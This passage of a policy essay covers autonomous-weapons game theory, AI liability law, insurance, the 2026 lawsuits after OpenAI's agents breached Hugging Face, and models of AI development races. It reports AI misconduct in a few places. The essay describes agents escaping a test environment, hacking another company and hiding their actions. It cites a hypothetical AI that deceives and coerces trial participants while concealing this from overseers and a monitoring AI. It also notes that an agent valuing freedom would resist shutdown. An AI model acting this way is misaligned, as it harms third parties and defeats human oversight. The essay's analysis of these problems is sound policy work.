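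The calculation so far ignores the enemy's weapons, which could also escape control and harm both sides. Suppose two equally strong countries each choose whether to keep humans in control, each country's weapons independently have a 10% chance of escaping, and k is 2. If only one country hands over control, it is certain to win if its weapons stay under control. The table shows the average result for one country.

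| | Rival keeps humans in control | Rival hands over control |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in control | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Hand over control | 0.70 | 0.03 |

Each country does better by handing over control, whatever its rival does, so both hand it over and end up far worse off than if neither had. The chance that at least one side loses control is then 19%. Under these assumptions, a country keeps humans in control regardless of its rival's choice only if k is above 4.5.

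Leaders' beliefs about the risk therefore matter a great deal. If they put the chance of losing control at 10%, handing over control when their rival keeps humans in control benefits them only while k is below 4. If they put it at 1%, doing so benefits them until k reaches 49. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this probability for future weapons, and leaders who are losing a war have a strong incentive to choose a low one.

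### US policy on autonomous weapons

US policy requires reviews of autonomous weapons to make sure commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The word "appropriate" leaves room for weapons that attack without a person approving each target. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the further difficulty that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

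The competitive argument in the table is putting pressure on the policy. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without publishing it, and Bloomberg reporters later reviewed the document. According to NDTV's version of their report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine describes current practice as a human initiating each action and envisions systems in which AI initiates actions while a human monitors them. It adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

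*Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reported that President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. A memorandum that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* (Formosa Deportiva), another version of the Bloomberg report. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for its initial operation, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

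MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes a letter in which the officials in charge of the project wrote, "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." If waiting for a human slows a drone down, the drone will tend to do worse in such contests unless the judges also score human control. Selecting systems this way offers some protection, since commanders will reject a drone that attacks its own side in an exercise. It offers less protection against a fault that appears only in a real war, or one that harms civilians without causing a defeat.

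The Pentagon is stricter about software. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, guidance in force since September 2026 requires humans to review and approve AI-generated changes to code that is critical to security or safety. Reviewers can do this before a battle begins, so the delay does less harm than it would when a missile is approaching. They could still become as overloaded as the reviewers at He and colleagues' company.

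### Why the rule is weaker between states

Within the EU or California, a government can fine a company that avoids human oversight or ban its product, but no government can do that to a rival army. A country that adopts a strict rule alone puts itself in the top row of the table, while its rival can still choose the bottom row. The country can also repeal or suspend its own rule in a crisis, which a bank cannot do with the AI Act.

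An international agreement could bind both sides. In October 2026, a UN General Assembly committee approved a resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations on autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, then met in Geneva. On 21 November they agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons, but left open whether it would be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", although the secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target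 people.

According to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), nearly 100 countries pushed for binding rules at the conference, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Countries that want binding rules could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, but the countries whose armies worry them most could refuse to join.

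Verification would be difficult even if every major power signed. Inspectors can count missiles or look for a banned type of warhead, but a drone that waits for human approval may be physically identical to one that doesn't. A government could field drones that need approval for every strike, pass an inspection, and remove the requirement with a software update once a war began.

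## Liability for harm done by AI agents

Liability lets a company decide what precautions to take but makes it pay for any harm that follows, whereas an oversight rule sets the precautions in advance. In the loan example, having to pay for harm would be enough to make careful checking worthwhile for the bank. Liability is the remedy most directly meant to change payoffs. If a company always had to pay for the harm it caused, it could not profit from a risk that cost other people more than it saved the company.

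Economists call harm that falls on outsiders a negative externality. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that such harm is the core policy problem of frontier AI. Governments can tax carbon because every ton emitted does about the same damage, even though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Weil thinks that with AI, nobody can measure the risk in a developer's decisions well enough to tax it, but people can often trace the harm to whoever built or ran the system.

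### Negligence and strict liability

In a hypothetical case, a safeguard costs $10 million, and a developer that skips it creates a 1% chance of $5 billion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $5 billion = $50 million, so the safeguard's value to society is five times its cost.

Under negligence, an injured person must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. A well-known test, from the American judge Learned Hand, treats a precaution as reasonable if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. But the injured person first has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken, and Weil expects this to be extremely difficult with AI (*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*). Courts also don't accept not building the system at all as a precaution.

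Strict liability holds people responsible for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. American courts apply it to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and carry a large risk even when everyone is careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Courts or legislatures could extend the doctrine to AI systems that developers can't predict or control.

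The two rules differ most for a developer that has already taken every standard precaution. Suppose a 0.2% chance of the $5 billion harm remains, an expected harm of $10 million. Under negligence the developer would owe nothing if the harm occurred, so it gains nothing by spending $3 million on research that would halve the remaining risk. Under strict liability the same research cuts its expected liability by $5 million. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, since nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable and the established precautions may not be enough.

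Weil was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives and worry that strict liability would hinder innovation. He answers that strict liability discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. Some benefits of AI go to people who never pay the developer, but he would use grants or prizes to reward developers for these. He argues that excusing developers from liability for part of the harm they cause is a clumsy subsidy, because careless developers would gain the most.

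### A developer with little to lose

Liability gives the developer in the example a $50 million incentive to be careful only if it could pay $5 billion in damages. A developer with $500 million in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million. Skipping the safeguard saves it $10 million, so on average it comes out $5 million ahead of a careful rival, even under strict liability. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. Weil points out in the magazine Noema that a company already facing bankruptcy has no financial reason to care whether the harm gets worse.

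Liability deters this developer only if it has more than $1 billion to lose. Competition could therefore favour firms with few assets, and a rich firm has a reason to put its riskiest work into a subsidiary that has little to lose. The leading AI developers have far more than $1 billion, but the harms that worry Weil are also far larger than $5 billion, and a large enough catastrophe could leave no working court to hear the case.

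### Charging developers for near misses

Weil proposes making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. After a small accident, a court would use punitive damages to charge the developer for the catastrophe it had risked. Courts award these damages on top of compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness.

He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces them, and hides this from its human overseers and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

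Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula for one plaintiff's award:

S = N × (C_P / C_T) × (E_P / E_A)

Here N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C_P is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C_T is the total expected harm that the developer could compensate. The elasticity E_P is 1 if precautions that halve the expected harm to this plaintiff also halve the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10%. E_A is the average elasticity over all compensable harms. In the clinical trial, N is $2 billion, C_P is one hundredth of C_T, and E_P equals E_A, so the formula gives $20 million.

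The size of the award depends heavily on how a court measures C_T. The formula defines it as expected harm, but Weil suggests that estimating it mostly means counting the harm the system actually did. The two differ if the accident was unlikely. Suppose the system had only a 10% chance of harming the participants this way. If the court uses the actual harm of $10 million, the developer has a 10% chance of facing a $2 billion award, and so expects to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. If the court uses the expected harm of $1 million, the total award rises to $20 billion. The developer then expects to pay the full $2 billion, which in theory restores the right incentive, but few companies could pay a $20 billion award, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

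The proposal therefore works best when catastrophes are much rarer than the small accidents that give warning of them, a limit Weil accepts. Developers who expect few warnings may rationally take too much risk.

Developers might also prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil concedes this in a reply to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and he relies on the elasticities to prevent it. When a case reaches court, the elasticities help by reducing awards for injuries that have little to do with the larger danger. But a developer that prevents every small accident faces no lawsuit, so there is no award to adjust, and the remedy would reward the developer for looking safe even if the catastrophic risk remained.

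Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases, and no precedent bases them on harm that never happened. The award in the clinical trial is also 200 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. A legislature can't simply overrule that. Weil notes that some precedents support high multiples, but he expects reform to come more from legislation than from the courts.

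A jury would also have to estimate N. Weil suggests that evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, how likely the system is to be capable of it and how likely it would be to take that route if capable. The sum of the expected harms would be a minimum, since evaluators won't think of every route. The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked before deployment, based on what the developer knew or should have known. Published safety frameworks could serve as evidence of that knowledge. Any policy for reducing AI risk depends on a similar estimate, as Weil points out, and a jury at least knows how one system failed.

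### Insurance before deployment

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for systems that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough capital to insure itself. Developers would therefore pay for the risk up front, even if their managers thought an accident unlikely.

Suppose the law in the worked example requires $5 billion of cover. An insurer that knows a developer has skipped the safeguard must charge at least $50 million more to break even. The table shows how this changes the developer's decision, leaving out the insurer's costs and profit.

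| Situation | Expected cost of skipping the safeguard | Net gain from skipping it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer could pay $5 billion itself | $50 million | −$40 million |
| Developer has $500 million and no insurance | $5 million | +$5 million |
| Insurer covers $5 billion and prices the risk | $50 million | −$40 million |
| Insurer prices the risk, but victims can trace the harm in only 10% of cases | $5 million | +$5 million |
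| Insurer can't tell who skipped the safeguard | No extra cost | +$10 million |

Insurance gives the careful developer the advantage in the third row and loses it again in the fourth. An insurer pays only when somebody brings a successful claim, so it has no reason to charge for harm that nobody can trace. Writing p for the chance of harm, L for the insured amount and d for the detection probability, the unsafe developer loses its advantage when

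p × d × L > the saving from skipping the safeguard

With the figures above, d has to exceed 20%. If the law required only $2 billion of cover, d would have to exceed 50%.

In the last row every developer pays the same premium, so a careless developer keeps all the money it saves by taking less care. To charge that developer more, insurers would need to inspect developers' work, and like auditors, they would struggle to tell a real safeguard from one that merely passes an inspection. They have more reason than auditors to try, since they lose their own money when they are wrong.

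Van der Merwe and his co-authors suggest the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 as a model. It required American nuclear operators to insure themselves up to a limit and capped their liability there, leaving the public to bear any losses above it. Weil rejects this for AI because he wants developers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. The arithmetic supports him, since with a cap of $500 million even a very rich developer would expect to pay only $5 million for skipping the safeguard.

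Compulsory insurance could also keep out small competitors, including careful ones. Suppose a newcomer's system has a 0.02% chance of causing the $5 billion harm, which makes a fair premium $1 million. An insurer with no record of past losses might allow for a 0.2% chance and charge $10 million, while a large rival insures itself and avoids the mark-up. Weil's scheme reduces this problem by tying the required cover to dangerous capabilities, so most small firms would need very little. A small firm whose product could do $5 billion of damage would still pay a great deal. On his reasoning it should, but that doesn't help a careful newcomer whose insurer overcharges it for lack of data.

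No insurance policy would cover a $1 trillion loss. Lawfare's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* proposes making frontier developers share liability for losses that large. Suppose that, in the worked example, the careless developer pays its $500 million and nine rivals split the remaining $4.5 billion. The careless developer still gains $5 million by skipping the $10 million safeguard, and each rival expects to lose $5 million as a result. Together the rivals expect to lose $45 million, so they have a strong reason to make the careless developer install the safeguard, or even to buy it themselves. The proposal depends on rivals being able to inspect and pressure one another.

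Liability would still not cover some competitors and some harms. Weil suggests that the United States and China could agree to enforce each other's court judgments, but doubts such a treaty is feasible. He also concedes that liability can't deal with the pressure developers put on one another. If Meta released a model that helped Chinese developers catch up, and OpenAI then took less care to stay ahead and caused an accident, no court would hold Meta responsible.

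### Paying for an agent that has no money

All these incentives act on the developer. The law has other ways of influencing a person who works on someone else's behalf, such as bonuses, fines, dismissal and disgrace. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) argues that these may not work on AI agents, which don't by default care about money or freedom. This is a problem for Tyler Cowen's suggestion that owners could manage AI agents with performance contracts. Building self-interest into an agent might backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. Penalties also wouldn't prevent the many failures that come from incompetence.

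Liability can still affect which agents survive, even if the agents themselves don't fear it. Fines made the agents in the arithmetic market more accurate, though none of them knew about the fines. Similarly, a developer that has to pay for an agent's harm will probably retrain, restrict or withdraw it, and rivals will be less keen to copy it. But this selection also favours agents whose harm nobody can trace, because they never lead to a claim.

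People will also struggle to watch agents closely enough to prevent harm. Kolt expects monitoring to be costly when agents work at superhuman speed and scale, and some tasks, such as running an online shop, have no clear standard for judging a decision. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways.

Under the rules for human agents, a person's liability for an agent's wrongdoing depends on how much control they have over the agent. Kolt warns that if courts applied these rules to AI agents, companies could avoid liability by controlling their agents less. He prefers to assign liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to pay for it. American agency law already has a useful rule that makes people liable for carelessly selecting, training or supervising an agent. Under a similar rule for AI, reasonable care would include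 human oversight, and a company could not excuse itself by leaving an agent unwatched.

The details of the standard also affect competition. Expecting more of an agent built for medicine than of a general assistant asked a medical question seems fair, but Kolt observes that it might lead rich developers such as OpenAI and Google to avoid specialised agents, leaving them to poorer firms that make less safe ones. Those firms would also be less able to pay damages.

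### Tracing the harm

Whether an AI agent's harm falls under strict liability or negligence may depend on whether a court classifies the agent as a product or a service. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, explain that American courts usually apply strict liability to harm from a defective product, and the victim can sue any company in the supply chain. For a service, courts usually apply negligence. In that case, a company that uses an agent may be liable for choosing it carelessly or failing to supervise it, and sometimes for the agent's own wrongdoing.

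Software resembles both a product and a service, and Gabison and Xian think agents move closer to services as they become more autonomous. If courts agree, claims could become harder to win as agents become harder to control. Gabison and Xian write that courts might avoid this by inferring carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too opaque to examine, or by treating the use of many interacting agents as a dangerous activity and applying strict liability.

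Tracing harm becomes harder when agents from different companies work together. One agent may split a task among others, which may bring in still more agents, so the harm can result from several agents' decisions combined. Making only the coordinating agent's provider liable gives the other providers no reason to improve. Courts can divide the damages by each company's contribution, but Gabison and Xian note that courts dislike doing so because the shares are hard to estimate. When courts can't separate the causes, they may hold each company liable for all the damages.

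If agents from three companies together cause $90 million of harm and the companies split liability equally, each owes $30 million. If each is liable for the whole amount and two are bankrupt, the third pays $90 million, however careful it was. The second rule protects victims and gives solvent companies a reason to choose their partners well. But it also weakens each company's incentive to be careful itself, and a poor, careless company loses no more than it would under equal shares.

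A company could exploit these difficulties by spreading a task over many agents or by keeping poor records. But developers can design AI agents to record what they do in far more detail than a human employee would. Kolt discusses proposals for such logs and for identifiers that show when an agent is involved. If logs are missing, courts could presume that the agent caused the harm, which would strengthen the incentive to keep them.

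### The law in Europe and the United States

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a rule of this kind, the AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company was at fault, courts could also have presumed in some cases that the fault had caused the AI's output, unless the company showed otherwise. This would have made harm easier to trace while keeping the requirement to prove fault. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so.

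Europeans can still use a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability for defective products, but only individuals can claim compensation, which covers losses such as injury, damaged property or destroyed data. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company would have to rely on national law.

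Two bills introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would create a federal product liability claim against developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from certain claims over tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers publish information about how their models work.

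California considered a similar exchange in Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the bill originally gave developers a defence against certain claims if an approved private body had certified their systems. In the worked example, if a certificate blocked claims, a developer could skip the safeguard and keep the $10 million, less the cost of certification, as long as the certifier didn't notice that the safeguard was missing.

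The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such protection. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which developers don't have to use. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A careful developer can show its audit to a jury, but the victim can still argue that the audit missed something. Companies may pay the auditors who assess them, but the payment terms can't depend on the result.

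### Lawsuits over the 2026 breaches

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment where OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to Mint's *OpenAI sued after 700-agent AI swarm hacked Hugging Face*, outside investigators found that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. Gabison and Xian had limited their analysis to systems of up to tens of agents, because they did not expect much larger ones to be widely used soon. Deciding whom to sue was still fairly simple in this case, since one company ran all the agents.

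Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in a complaint dated 29 September. LASST accuses the company of breaking California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It wants the court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and to make the company change its development practices. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI* (2026) reports that lawyers consulted by CNBC described the suit as the first public case seeking to hold a developer responsible for an incident caused by AI systems acting on their own.

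The suit relies on a California law in force since January 2026, which *New Laws 2026* lists as AB 316. The law bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This removes the excuse that worried Kolt, but a plaintiff must still prove the rest of the case. LASST alleges that OpenAI "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. OpenAI might reply that it didn't know what its agents were doing. The law may not bar that defense, because it concerns what OpenAI knew and may not count as blaming the AI.

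Hugging Face is not a party to the suit. LASST claims the right to sue for unfair competition because, it says, it had to divert staff and resources to explaining the incident to regulators and the public, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. The court may not accept this argument. Liability works only if someone with a valid claim wants to sue, and a hacked company may prefer to stay on good terms with a major AI developer.

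California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, can sue without having suffered a loss himself. On 16 November he sued OpenAI for public nuisance and unfair competition, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. His complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 incidents. No court has tested these allegations, and they don't mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

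The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. IBTimes UK also reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the intruding agent. Counting each of those as a violation by both defendants would bring the total to $88 million. Unlike damages, neither total depends on how much harm the agents did. The orders that Bonta and LASST want could cost OpenAI more than the penalties if they slow its development of new models.

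## Safety rules in models and experiments of a development race

A court order that slows a developer down hurts it most when its rivals keep going. Nobody has good data on how AI developers trade safety for speed in that situation, so researchers have studied the tradeoff with game theory, with games that volunteers play for small sums of money, and lately with language models playing instead of volunteers.

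### Racing to the precipice

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

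A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, the teams don't mind who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es to it. The cost is that its AI is less safe by x if it wins, which happens one time in n. The two effects balance at

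s = μ / (ne)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. Extra teams and extra enmity both reduce safety, while a larger μ, which makes skill matter more than skimping, increases it. With μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams take every precaution, but five teams settle at 0.4 and run a 60% risk of disaster. Halving the enmity cuts the five teams' risk to 20%.

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk of disaster. A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of s = c / (1 + e(n − 1)), so a weak team takes few precautions because it has no other hope of winning. If everyone's capability is public and e is 1, the leader can take precautions only up to the size of its lead over the second team. The table gives the risk of disaster with μ = 2 and e = 1.

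| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Adding a team can make the race safer. When teams know their own capability, with enmity at only 0.1 and μ at 1, going from two teams to three lowers the risk from about 39% to 37.5%, because the best of three teams tends to be more skilled than the best of two.

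The effect of knowledge in this model is a problem for disclosure laws, but it concerns knowledge of capability. A company that publishes impressive test scores shows its rivals how close the race is. The model doesn't cover the effect of publishing safety work, because teams never see each other's safety choices before making their own.

The model also shows why competitors might welcome a safety floor, a legal minimum of safety effort. In the race between five uninformed teams, each team expects a payoff of 0.4 × 1/5 = 0.08. If a law forced all five to take full precautions, each would still win a fifth of the time, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.20. All five would therefore vote for the law, even though none would take full precautions alone. Economists call such a rule a commitment device because it lets people bind themselves to something they would otherwise back out of.

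If one team is exempt from the law, that team does best by cutting its safety to about 0.7, which raises its chance of winning from 20% to 35%. The risk of disaster is then about 10%, still far below the original 60%. But the law now puts the teams it covers at a disadvantage, and its benefit will shrink if they copy the exempt team or move to where it is.

### When punishing unsafe developers helps

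Teams in that model work out their best strategy in advance. In *To Regulate or Not*, Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020) instead let developers copy whoever is doing well, which makes the race more like selection. Developers race in pairs. As in Bova and colleagues' model of auditing, an unsafe developer is faster, here by a factor of s (which now stands for speed), but with probability p a setback wipes out its gains.

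If the prize is close and large enough to dwarf ordinary earnings, the average payoffs per unit of time, as a share of what a lone safe winner would earn, are roughly these:

| | Against a safe rival | Against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe developer | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe developer | s(1 − p) | s(1 − p)/2 |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if s(1 − p) is below 1, where p is the risk of a setback. But in a population split evenly between safe and unsafe developers, the safe ones do better only if 3s(1 − p) is below 1. With s = 1.5, the first condition holds once p exceeds 33% and the second once it exceeds 78%.

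Punishment is useful between 33% and 78%, where unsafe developers win although everyone would earn more if all were safe. Above 78%, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Below 33%, the gain in speed is worth the risk to the developers as a group, and punishing them for taking it stifles useful work. The same researchers found that when the prize is a long way off, under some conditions society would gain if developers took more risks than they choose to.

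The punishment also has to be large enough. If the setback risk is 50% and a regulator slows unsafe developers from a speed of 1.5 to 1.1, an unsafe developer still reaches the prize before a safe rival. It earns 0.55, while two safe developers earn 0.50 each, so competition still favours being unsafe. The unsafe developer starts losing races only when the regulator pushes its speed below 1, which an order to halt training could do.

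*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2021), by the same four researchers, compared punishment with rewards that speed up safe developers. In several scenarios, rewards encouraged safety without the over-regulation that punishment can cause. In the model from a 2022 follow-up, *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development*, developers chose whether to promise to be safe, and those who broke the promise were punished. Developers of low-risk technology could decline to promise and continue development.

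These results are hard to turn into policy because a regulator would need to know p, and nobody knows it for a future AI system. A regulator that puts the risk at 30% when it is really 40% would leave developers alone when punishment would help. The 33% threshold is also based only on the developers' own gains and losses. If setbacks hurt people outside the race, punishment becomes worthwhile at a lower risk, and a regulator might reasonably care more about those people than about the developers.

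### A floor in the wrong place

Both models treat a developer as one company that controls the safety of its product. In practice, one company often trains a general model and another adapts it for hospitals, banks or schools. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) modelled such a pair and found that a minimum safety standard for the second company can leave the final product less safe than no rule would.

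The general-purpose developer moves first and brings the technology to safety level β₀. The adapter then raises it to β₁. They share revenue r for each unit of final safety, with a fraction δ going to the developer, and each pays a cost that grows with the square of its own contribution:

Developer: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Adapter: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

If either company walks away, both get nothing. A regulator can set a floor θ_G on β₀, a floor θ_D on β₁, or both.

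In this example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Without a rule, each company contributes 0.25, the product reaches 0.5, and each earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

If a rule now requires the adapter to deliver safety of at least 0.4, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The developer knows that the adapter must reach 0.4 even if the developer contributes nothing. By contributing nothing, the developer earns 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, slightly more than before. The adapter does all the work and keeps 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is still better than walking away.

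| Rule | Developer's contribution | Final safety | Developer earns | Adapter earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Adapter must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Adapter must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, adapter 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With these numbers, a floor on the adapter alone backfires if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. A higher floor raises safety, but the developer contributes only enough to stop the adapter from quitting, and takes all the profit. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor on the adapter will backfire however the companies split the revenue, provided each gets a share. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the developer's share is small. With a share of 20%, it runs from 0.45 to 0.5.

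The size of the harm depends on the details. In the paper's example, where the companies also renegotiate their shares to maximise joint profit, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

The last two rows of the table show how the floors act as a commitment device. Both companies would like a deal in which the developer contributes 0.5 and the adapter brings the product to 1.0, since each would earn 0.25. But once the developer has contributed 0.5, the adapter can stop at 0.75 and earn 0.313. The developer would then get only 0.125, so it doesn't make the deal. Floors on both companies prevent the adapter from stopping early, and each company would pay up to about 0.06 for such a rule.

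This result may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation, but it depends on buyers paying for safety. Revenue in the model rises with β₁; otherwise, neither company would have a reason to contribute more than the law required. In a second version, buyers pay for performance as well as safety, and weak floors on the adapter can still backfire. Both versions assume that regulators can measure safety and that companies that stay in business meet the floor. Neither includes a competing developer, so a careless supplier can't take business from a careful one.

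The warning about placement still applies to some real laws. Article 14 of the EU AI Act binds providers as well as deployers, but California's No Robo Bosses Act binds employers and places no comparable duty on the companies that make the software. The model implies that a software company could put less work into making its output easy to check, because its customers have to check it anyway. Whether any company would do so depends on whether employers could switch to a better supplier, which the adapter in the model can't do.

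### What people did in a race

Formal models assume that competitors respond to incentives in a particular way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people actually respond. They recruited 471 people through the online platform Prolific, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant.

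In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe play advanced a player by 1 step and unsafe play by 1.5. The round also paid a small sum in the experiment's currency:

| | Rival plays safe | Rival plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Play safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Play unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

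The average race should last nine rounds, which gives the following expected earnings for players who never change their behaviour.

| | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always unsafe, against a safe rival | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always safe, against an unsafe rival | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

A ban on unsafe play would more than double the earnings of two unsafe players when the maximum risk is 60%, but would slightly reduce them when it is 10%. *To Regulate or Not* shows the same pattern.

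Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and both were wrong. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the rates of unsafe play were almost identical, at 56.4% and 55.8%. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was −0.03, and researchers usually call 0.2 small. They also expected people's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

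The researchers added the 10% treatment after seeing that behaviour didn't match their original model. Unsafe play was more common in this treatment, at 64.0%, with an effect size (d) of about 0.3 against each of the other two. However, this group took part months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other treatments. Once the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and risk preference, the differences between treatments were no longer significant.

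The design may explain why a higher risk made so little difference. A player who is only half a step ahead wins the whole prize. Against a rival who always plays safe, playing one of the nine rounds unsafely raises expected earnings from 59 to about 103 when the maximum risk is 60%, and to about 99 when it is 90%. Some unsafe play raises expected earnings in every treatment, so a player who understood this had little reason to care which treatment they were in.

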